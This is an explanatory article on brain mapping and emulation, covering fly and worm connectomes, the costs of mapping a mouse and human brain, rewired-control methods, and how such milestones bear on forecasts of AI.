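# What progress in brain mapping and emulation implies for AI forecasts

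## What a connectome is and how it could bear on AI forecasts

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Researchers have completed connectomes for a few small animals, including a worm and the fruit fly, and use them to build computer models that test how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring explains. The most ambitious version of such a model is a whole brain emulation, a running software copy of an entire brain, which remains hypothetical for humans. The field interests AI forecasters because the human brain is the only generally intelligent system we know to be possible, and copying it or learning from it might be a way to build another.

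### Neurons, synapses and the wiring matrix

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. A typical neuron adds up its inputs and, when the total crosses a threshold, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the contacts with other neurons. There it pushes the next neuron towards its threshold (at an excitatory synapse) or away from it (at an inhibitory one).

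*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), an explainer on fly brain models, shows how to write a connectome's wiring as one matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. In a three-neuron example, neuron 1 is a sensory cell with 5 excitatory synapses onto neuron 2 and 12 onto neuron 3. Neuron 2 has 8 inhibitory synapses onto neuron 3, which drives a muscle.

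| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to 2** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **to 3** | 12 | −8 | 0 |

If each synapse counts as one unit of input, neuron 3 receives 12 − 8 = 4 units when neurons 1 and 2 fire together. If neuron 1 fires steadily and neuron 3 needs 10 units to fire, the same matrix can produce two different outcomes, depending on how much input neuron 2 needs to fire. If neuron 2 needs only 4 units, the 5 it receives make it fire, and its inhibition cuts neuron 3's input from 12 to 4, so the muscle twitches and then goes slack. If neuron 2 needs 6 units, it stays silent and the muscle keeps contracting.

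A connectome leaves out firing thresholds, the strength and delay of each synapse, and the chemicals that modulate many neurons at once. It usually also leaves out electrical synapses, which are direct electrical links between cells. Modellers have to guess this unmeasured physiology, borrow it from other experiments or fit it. According to Mineault, most start from the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model cell that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold.

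A connectome also records a brain's wiring at a single moment. Synapses change with experience, which is how brains learn, and neuroscientists call this plasticity. Fly brains look much alike from one fly to the next, and Mineault attributes much of their function to the wiring itself, whereas function in the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A connectome therefore probably captures more about a fly's brain than it would about a mouse's.

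### Simulation and emulation

The programme of turning maps into running brains goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They took the word "emulation" from computer science and gave it a fairly strict meaning. Let a system have an internal state *x* that changes by a rule *f*, given inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

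x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from how the states are labelled. Brains are probably chaotic, so even a perfect copy would diverge from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done.

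*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrates it with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary will imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory, or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so no amount of training on the diary can recover the rest. Similarly, nobody can tell from a video whether a model that walks like a fly is a simulation or an emulation.

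An emulation matches its original only down to some chosen level of detail, and brain emulation depends on some such level being good enough. Engineers can emulate a computer chip by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains have a similar cut-off and accept that emulation is infeasible without one. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants put the cut-off somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also follows the chemistry inside each cell. That is a wide range, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details matter among the field's central unsolved problems.

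### What emulation requires

Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities: recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure, and building a running model with a body to control. The 2008 list was scanning, translating the scan into software, and simulation. The three-neuron example shows why recording living animals is now listed separately. If the map omits the thresholds, researchers have to infer them from how the neurons behave, then make further recordings to check the result.

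Recording is also where the field is furthest behind. Several complete connectomes exist, but nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes. Recordings of the larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80 per cent coverage, but the methods used are mostly too slow to detect individual spikes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary published alongside the full report, names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

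The 2008 roadmap starts with a simple animal such as the worm, then moves to an insect or snail, small mammals, large mammals and finally humans. The gaps between these stages are very large. For the insect stage, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a good test, which is to train the animal before scanning it and then check whether the emulation still has the trained response.

| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
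| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 in the whole body |
| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 in the brain; about 166,000 with the nerve cord |
| Mouse | 63–70 million in the brain |
| Human | 61–99 billion in the brain |

The animal figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. For humans, almost everyone quotes 86 billion neurons. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that number to a study of four male brains, whose data support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other count Goriely found, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. The uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting, since a human brain has around a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain on either count.

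### Why claims about wiring need a rewired control

A model built on the fly's connectome can do something fly-like without the wiring being responsible, because a large network with a trained component attached can learn many things whatever its wiring. In September 2026, videos of fly connectomes playing Beat Saber and Doom circulated online. Mineault looked at the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. He called the connectome "beside the point" in the demos where builders had trained a flexible controller on top of it or trained its own connections.

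Researchers can test this by running the same model on a rewired control, which keeps each neuron's number of connections but shuffles its partners. The usual method picks two connections, *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, and replaces them with *a* to *d* and *c* to *b*. It rejects any swap that would duplicate a connection or join a neuron to itself, and repeats this many thousands of times. (The three-neuron network above is too small to allow even one swap.) If the model performs better with the real wiring than with a set of these controls, it matters which neurons connect to which. If it performs equally well with both, a cruder property explains the result, such as a few neurons having very many connections.

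*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows that the apparent benefit of real wiring can depend on the networks' starting settings. The task was to tell which way an edge moves, using a network wired like the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. After five training steps, the real wiring had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for a random network, but both had started from settings already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the gap shrank to 0.002, in favour of the random network. The real wiring had also seemed to need less neural activity, but what was left of that advantage disappeared against a rewired control.

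I would not read this as proof that fly wiring is useless for learning, and neither does Dhiman.

Training stopped after ten steps, and Liu, whose own study appears below, notes that the conclusions are explicitly limited to that range. The rewiring was also light, at about 0.17 swaps per connection, which left at least two thirds of the original connections in place. By comparison, *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) describes ten attempted swaps per connection.

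A control can also be biased against the real wiring. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), randomised networks at first out-evolved a compressed fly connectome. The standard shuffles had sent about a tenth of the smell output directly to the neurons that command movement, whereas in the real wiring smell signals pass through several synapses first.

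Unmeasured physiology can also bias comparisons between real and rewired networks. If a modeller adjusts thresholds until the real wiring works and then reuses them for the rewired networks, the comparison favours the real wiring. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured this effect in models of three fly circuits. In the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, one feature of the real wiring improved memory accuracy by 0.09 over a shuffled version, even when each network was tuned separately. When Liu allowed only physiology consistent with recordings from real flies, the real wiring's accuracy was 0.09 lower than the shuffled version's. But the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all at the physiological value those recordings imply, so the reversal reflects a fault in the model and is little evidence about the fly. Other claims held up under every method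 of tuning, including the claim that the fly's internal compass needs its particular wiring to hold a heading.

### Three routes from a milestone to a forecast

An emulation could itself be an AI. A faithful, running copy of a human brain would have human-level intelligence more or less by construction. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, thought that this path needed very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. This is because, according to the 2008 roadmap, emulators need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact, but not an explanation of how intelligence arises from them. But every step has to work at the scale of a human brain. An emulated fly would be a major scientific achievement but of little use as an AI, so on this route small-animal milestones count mainly as evidence that the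 method works and can be scaled up.

How much warning forecasters would get depends on which requirement for brain emulation is met last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations of gradually larger animals. If it is the understanding needed to turn scans into working models, the jump from simple to complex brains could be quick, because computers would already be powerful enough. If it is the capacity to scan enough tissue, the pace depends on funding.

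Brain-derived AI requires much less than emulation, because its builders would use principles found in brains without copying a whole one. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a cortical circuit and its learning rules that turn out to work as a general learning system. Bostrom expected emulation research to contribute to this kind of AI before it produced even a crude emulation. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* gives a similar reason for doubting that emulation will come first: people trying to emulate a brain would come to understand it along the way. A single transferable idea could be enough to make brain-derived AI possible, which makes it hard to forecast, because the number of neurons mapped doesn't show how close researchers are to finding that idea. Rewired controls are important here because if a shuffled network learns just as well, the detailed wiring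 is of no use to an AI designer on that task.

Older forecasts call this "neuromorphic AI", which causes confusion because engineers use "neuromorphic" to describe a kind of hardware. *Neuromorphic AI*, by Alex_Altair and plex, defines the forecasting term as AI that gets most of its functionality from the human brain and that its creators may not understand beyond what they need to run it. IBM's *What is neuromorphic computing?* traces the engineering term to the 1980s, when Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead built silicon neurons and a silicon retina. A neuromorphic chip uses spikes and local memory, largely in the hope of saving energy. It can run a network that isn't based on any connectome, and brain-derived AI could run on ordinary processors, so a new chip is not in itself a sign that anyone has learned how brains think.

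Finally, brain research can serve as evidence even if nobody builds anything from it. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and compared four ways of estimating the computing power that would match the human brain. He judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> basic arithmetic operations per second would be enough. Emulations of small animals could test the assumptions behind such estimates. If simple model neurons reproduce a fly's behaviour, including behaviour the model was not fitted to, the lower estimates become more plausible. If the model fails until it includes the chemistry inside each cell, the computing power needed for emulation rises steeply. A working emulation would show that a given amount of computing power is enough, but not whether a different design could manage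 with less.

Similarly, slow progress in reverse-engineering the nervous system of a worm with 300 neurons is a good reason to expect human brain emulation later, but a much weaker reason to expect AI later. Machine learning has advanced by training larger artificial networks on more data, without anyone having to decode a brain first.

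## Mapping brains: methods, costs and the distance to a mouse

Researchers make a connectome from a dead brain. They preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices, photograph every slice with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. Other programs find the synapses and predict which chemical each neuron releases. The same steps work for a worm, a fly and a mouse, so mapping a mouse brain is mainly a matter of money and labour. Until recently, proofreading was the largest part of every estimate of both.

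### From tissue to wiring matrix

Slicing destroys the sample, so researchers get one attempt at each brain. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut a fly's brain and nerve cord into 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and imaged them at 4 nanometres per pixel. For *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) used microscopes that shave tissue away with an ion beam and photograph each fresh surface, which gave a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction. Seven of these microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres.

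The output is a stack of grey images, which software aligns into one volume. Later steps cannot recover tissue that is damaged or missing at this point. Berg and colleagues lost some of the fly's light-sensing cells to damage at the edge of the sample, and the volume that Bates and colleagues imaged lacks an outer layer of about 9,390 neurons in the visual system.

Tracing software then divides the volume into cells. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the flood-filling networks that Google uses for this. Each is an artificial neural network that starts at a single pixel and identifies all the other pixels in the same object. Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. A split breaks one neuron into several pieces, so some of its synapses are missing from the wiring matrix. A merge fuses two neurons, so one cell's connections are attributed to another in the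 matrix.

Proofreaders scroll through the images, join the split pieces and cut merged cells apart. To check how well this works, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues proofread 826 neurons again from FlyWire, their map of a female fly's brain (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). By volume, the two versions scored 99.2 per cent on a measure of agreement that penalises both missing and surplus parts. But this score can be high even when many synapses are missing, because most of a fly neuron's incoming synapses sit on thin twigs, which add little volume and which proofreaders often leave detached. In the finished map, 93.7 per cent of the sending sides of synapses belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sides do.

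A "complete" connectome contains nearly every neuron but less than half of the detected synapses. Berg and colleagues detected 312 million receiving sites in a male fly and could place both ends of the synapse on proofread neurons for 40.1 per cent of them, which gives the 125 million connections that Januszewski and Jain report. In the map by Bates and colleagues, the share is 18 per cent. Modellers are therefore working with a sample of each neuron's inputs. The sample seems fair for strong connections, since Bates and colleagues found that relative synapse counts between matching cell types agree well across the different fly maps. I would trust the weak connections much less.

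Synapse detection also adds errors. In the male map, about 82 per cent of the detected synapses are real, and the software finds about 81 per cent of the real ones. To reduce false connections, researchers usually ignore any connection with fewer than five synapses. If 18 per cent of detections are false and the errors are independent, the chance that all five synapses in a connection are false is 0.18<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 5,000. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, a study of fly wiring, cites an accuracy of about 95 per cent for connections that pass this filter. The filter also removes real but weak connections, and FlyWire researchers found a threshold of two synapses more suitable in the visual system. Modellers who choose different thresholds can therefore get different connection matrices from the same map.

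Finally, a network predicts from the images which transmitter each synapse uses. Dorkenwald and colleagues pool these predictions to assign each neuron a single transmitter. They treat acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory, which gives the matrix its plus and minus signs. This is an approximation, because some fly neurons release more than one transmitter. If the software misclassifies an inhibitory neuron as excitatory, every entry in that neuron's column has the wrong sign. The matrix also omits electrical synapses, because finding them would take sharper images than FlyWire had.

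### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in grey but reveal very little about their chemistry. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the details. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares the polymer to the absorbent material in nappies. Light microscopes cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue swells to 20 times its original width, points 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. In practice, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best methods resolve about 20 nanometres sideways, which is enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex.

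The main advantage of expanding tissue is that researchers can then apply fluorescent labels that stick to particular proteins. The labels can show which receptors sit at a synapse and which type of cell a neuron is. This would fill in part of the unmeasured physiology, but researchers would still have to study living neurons to learn what firing threshold or synaptic strength a given set of proteins implies.

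Labels can also make tracing easier. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has neurons produce different combinations of proteins, so that each cell carries its own barcode and shows up in its own colour. Ten proteins, each either present or absent, would allow 1,024 combinations. If a thin fibre disappears from view, software can match the pieces on either side of the gap by their barcode, without a person tracing the fibre. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists lower cost and higher accuracy in whole mammalian brains as the aim.

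As of late 2025 these were still separate demonstrations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that fast light microscopes had imaged entire mouse brains, but at too low a resolution to trace every connection, and that the methods sharp enough for tracing had covered only small pieces of brain. They describe barcode matching as a proof of concept. Nobody has yet made a whole-brain connectome this way, so all the maps below come from electron microscopy.

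### The maps so far

White and colleagues published the first worm connectome in 1986, combining data from several animals, each with about 300 neurons. Researchers have since added about ten more connectomes, covering both sexes and several stages of development.

Mapping the fly's brain took much longer. In 2018 Davi Bock's laboratory released its images of a female's brain, 21 million of them according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Google and its partners published a proofread map of about half of another female's brain in 2020, with 25,000 neurons. The FlyWire map, built from Bock's images, followed in October 2024 with 139,255 neurons. Fly laboratories around the world first proofread the neurons they cared about. Paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge, helped by volunteers, then proofread most of the rest.

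FlyWire maps the fly's brain but not its nerve cord. Separate maps of the cord existed, but they came from other flies, and researchers had matched only a minority of the roughly 3,100 neurons that run between brain and cord. This made it hard to follow a signal from the eye to a leg muscle. Bates and colleagues solved the problem with BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), a map of both in a single female, published in *Nature* in June 2026. They also identified which muscles, sense organs and internal organs many of the neurons serve. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, called the earlier maps "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

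Berg and colleagues' map of a male fly's complete nervous system, released as a preprint in October 2025, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. With 166,691 neurons, it is the largest finished connectome. Having maps of both sexes also makes it easier to tell real differences between animals from mistakes in a map. Berg and colleagues matched 96.4 per cent of the male's brain neurons to a cell type in FlyWire, a female map, and revised the cell types of about 4 per cent of FlyWire's neurons in the process. An earlier comparison of two female maps had led researchers to revise over 44 per cent of the cell types, so the list of fly cell types appears to be stabilising.

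| Map | Published | Neurons | Proofreading | Per neuron | Synapses with both ends identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire (female brain) | October 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years | 28 minutes | about 42% |
| BANC (female brain and cord) | June 2026 | 155,916 | 38.6 person-years | 30 minutes | 18% |
| Male brain and cord | September 2026 | 166,691 | 44 person-years | 32 minutes | 40% |

The times per neuron assume a working year of 2,000 hours, and the BANC count includes neurons that are only roughly proofread. Labour per neuron did not fall from one map to the next. The projects overlapped, so this is an imperfect test of progress in tracing software, but the large savings described below have yet to appear in a finished fly connectome.

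The larval zebrafish brain will probably be the next to be fully mapped. Several teams have imaged whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, and software has traced the neurons, but proofreading continues. Schons expected one full connectome in 2026, from a fish in which researchers had first recorded about 70,000 neurons while it behaved. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming, although Google and its partners had released a preliminary dataset combining activity and structure from the same fish. Such paired data are valuable because a modeller can check a neuron's wiring against its recorded activity, but they are expensive to collect. Schons puts the cost of this project at more than $10 million since 2019.

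### What a mouse would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall in about four decades. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion.

But a mouse neuron takes much longer to proofread than a fish or fly neuron. Schons estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, which fits the table above, and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has longer and more numerous branches. He estimates that proofreading alone would cost about $1,000 per rodent neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain.

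The best-known estimate, from a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, is lower. According to Schons's summary, imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and the project would take up to 17 years. Proofreading would therefore cost $100–300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons, between a tenth and a third of what Schons gives as the going rate.

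Automated proofreading changes this sum more than anything else. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, includes a network that learned what the branches and proportions of real neurons look like from thousands of examples that people had checked. When the software considers joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron would be, so PATHFINDER rejects many bad joins that a person would otherwise have to find. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold. Google has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate by adding synthetic neurons to the training data.

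| Starting point | Proofreading per neuron | Proofreading, whole mouse | Total with imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome estimate | $100–300 | $7–21 billion | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| Wellcome estimate, 80-fold cut | $1.25–3.75 | $88–263 million | $290–560 million |
| Schons's current rate | $1,000 | $70 billion | about $70 billion |
| Schons's current rate, 80-fold cut | $12.50 | $875 million | $1.1–1.2 billion |

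If the 80-fold cut holds up across a whole brain, a mouse connectome will go from unaffordable to costing about as much as a large scientific instrument. That is far from certain. Zanichelli and colleagues claim only that the new software brings the cost of proofreading down to roughly that of imaging for volumes of about a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is 500 times larger. Many fibres leave a small block before the software has to follow them very far, so good results there don't guarantee that it can trace an axon from one end of the brain to the other.

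Schons writes that a mouse map is now possible in about five years for $100 million. PATHFINDER alone cannot bring the cost that low, because the Wellcome figure for imaging is already two to three times as much. Reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging, presumably through expansion microscopy. In the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, once the microscopes are paid for. I find those estimates easier to reconcile with the table.

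The imaging estimate is also optimistic. Wellcome's plan has 20 electron microscopes running for five years, so each would need to cover about 5 cubic millimetres a year. The machines that imaged the male fly covered about 0.01. Part of the gap comes from the choice of resolution and microscope, since fly neurons are finer and need sharper images, and microscopes with many parallel beams are much faster. Still, Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with the methods of the time. Wellcome estimates that the images would fill about 500 petabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate around twice that. Compression should help a lot, as recent methods have shrunk such data by up to 128 times.

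### Mouse projects in 2026

No team has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, and current projects aim to map only a small part of one. The largest piece mapped so far, in the MICrONS dataset, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and most of its neurons have not yet been proofread.

The main public effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 as a planned ten-year programme. It aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*. Schons reports that the intermediate targets are to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

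One of its centres, led from Harvard, set out to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. This volume is ten times that of MICrONS but only about 2 per cent of a mouse brain. Harvard Gazette (2023) put the budget at $30 million from NIH and $3 million from Harvard and Princeton. Google supplies computing and analysis, and Google Research stated at the launch that the company takes no NIH money for this work.

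In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the project's grants, together worth more than $4 million, as part of its wider cuts at Harvard. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reported that the collaborators hoped for bridge funding from the university and were looking into moving the grant elsewhere. It is unclear whether NIH restored the money. FindATrial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps* lists the centre as NIH-funded under a newer application number, which suggests that it did but doesn't confirm it. Work on the mouse has continued, since Januszewski and Jain mention mapping part of its brain among the projects under way in September 2026.

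The rest of the programme looks steadier. A second mouse centre, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, received $5.6 million for the 2024 financial year, and its project period runs to August 2028, according to NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS* entry. The institute also runs the programme's coordination centre, which HigherGov listed in August 2026 as ongoing and funded until the end of 2029. NIH is still inviting proposals for new mapping technology, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* gives the next deadline as February 2027.

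All of this funding pays for methods and a few per cent of a brain. Even the Harvard team's original $33 million would cover only about a tenth of the lowest total in the cost table, so mapping a whole mouse brain will need a separate and much larger funding decision. Not everyone in the field wants to spend money on that. Bock, whose images made FlyWire possible, is now leading a $19 million effort to give other biologists access to the technology for smaller, comparative projects rather than produce another giant map.

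### From mouse to human

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, roughly 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. Scanning one at the imaging rate in Wellcome's plan would take 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times their figure for the mouse.

The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which Shapson-Coe and colleagues published in 2024. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 neurons that people had fully proofread. Experts took about 3.5 hours to proofread each neuron. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. An 80-fold cut would still leave nearly two million person-years. The true total is probably higher,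 because a block that small contains only part of most neurons.

Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, assuming software does nearly all the proofreading by then. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the whole process from tissue to finished map would have to cost about one cent per neuron.

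## The worm: why a complete wiring diagram was not enough

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons so similar from one animal to the next that biologists have named each one. White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986, and an ordinary computer is powerful enough to simulate them. Yet nobody has built a faithful emulation, because modellers lack measurements of much of the worm's physiology.

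### What the worm's map leaves out

Most worm neurons do not spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does the signal they pass on. That makes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron a poor starting point, because the modeller needs a curve relating each neuron's input to its output instead of a threshold. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) points out that graded signals do make experiments easier in one way, since recording and stimulation can be slower than with spikes.

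The signs of the connections (whether they excite or inhibit) are also uncertain. Fly researchers infer a synapse's sign from its transmitter, but in the worm the effect often depends on the receiving cell. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated a neuron that releases acetylcholine, which the fly maps treat as excitatory. It inhibited its target, a sensory neuron with an inhibitory receptor for acetylcholine. In another pair, the sending neuron releases glutamate, which inhibits its partner, but it also releases a second chemical that makes the overall effect excitatory. The strength of a connection is also hard to determine from the images, because the number of synapses is only a rough guide to it.

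Unlike the fly maps, the 1986 worm map included electrical synapses. It recorded about 600 of them and about 5,000 chemical synapses. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that worm maps often capture electrical synapses incompletely, and they list a definitive map of them among the projects the field still needs.

Neuropeptides are harder to deal with because they don't need a synapse. A neuron releases these small molecules into the surrounding fluid, and they act on any cell that has a matching receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, and biologists have matched 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

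Even genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. Nobody knows yet how much this matters for a simulation, but it complicates any attempt to combine one worm's wiring with another's recorded activity.

### One wiring diagram, two behaviours

In 2013 the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote that a wiring diagram alone would not reveal "the dynamics of even two neurons". A small example shows why. Take two graded neurons, A and B, each with one inhibitory synapse onto the other. Left alone, each would have an activity of 1. Let *g* be a positive number for how sensitive the neurons are to inhibition, which the map does not record:

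A(t+1) = max(0, 1 − g·B(t)),  B(t+1) = max(0, 1 − g·A(t))

Start with A active and B silent, and try two values of *g*.

| Step | A, g = 0.5 | B, g = 0.5 | A, g = 2 | B, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose A makes the worm crawl forwards and B makes it reverse. The sensitive pair then works as a switch, and the worm keeps going in whichever direction it started. The less sensitive pair has the same wiring matrix, but its two neurons drift to the same level, so the starting direction has no lasting effect.

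Suppose an experimenter records A but not B. If A falls to 0.75 at step 2, only *g* = 0.5 fits, and B's activity follows from the equations. If A stays at 1, *g* could be anything from 1 upwards, but B is silent for all of those values. So recording A is enough to predict B, even when the hidden parameter *g* remains uncertain.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. One artificial network, the "teacher", stood in for a brain. A "student" network received the teacher's wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their sensitivity. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked its predictions for the rest. The predictions were well above chance, including in networks wired like a movement circuit in the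 fly larva or the adult fly's internal compass, but the method failed when the student was not given the wiring.

The number of neurons an experimenter has to record depends on how many independent patterns make up the network's activity, not on how many neurons it has. This is encouraging for larger brains, if their activity turns out to consist of few such patterns. But the student network had all of the teacher's connections. In a real worm, some signals travel between neurons that are not connected by a synapse, and a model restricted to the wiring can't represent them.

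### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how common such signals are. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs (6 per cent) showed a reliable response. For many of the other pairs, the result was inconclusive.

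A signal can reach a neuron through several intermediate cells, so comparing these responses with raw synapse counts would have understated how well the map predicts them. Randi and colleagues instead built a model from the connectome and stimulated each neuron in it. They used gene expression to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. The wiring did help predict the measured responses. Neurons were more likely to respond when the stimulated neuron was directly connected to them than when it was distant, and measured responses tended to be larger where the model predicted large ones.

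However, the model failed to predict how strongly each neuron would respond. Its R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of the connections could have explained this mismatch, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements for every wired connection, without allowing any new connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. They then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring better than signals in ordinary worms did, but the match was still poor.

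The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which makes neuropeptides but has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The model predicted that three types of neuron would not react to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and some of these signals took less than a second. In the worm at least, it looks like a mistake to leave neuropeptides out of a model, although neuroscientists usually think of them as slow background influences.

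The model may also have fit poorly because its assumptions about timing are wrong or because the engineered worms were unhealthy, crawling at about a seventh of the normal speed when free. But neither RID's effects nor the finding that many directly wired pairs failed to respond depends on the model. A more serious limitation for anyone building an emulation is that Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time, so the atlas doesn't show how a neuron combines several inputs.

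Still, the atlas predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm better than the wiring did, so at least some of the missing information can be measured. Modellers have also started to test simulations against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulated movement circuit in which the modellers stimulate neurons one by one to produce a map they can compare with the atlas.

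### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

People have been trying to simulate the worm since the 1990s. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head, but they had used machine learning to find whatever neuron settings produced that reaction. In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who is himself trying to simulate the worm describes a recurring pattern in which modellers fill gaps in the data with values chosen to give the right behaviour.

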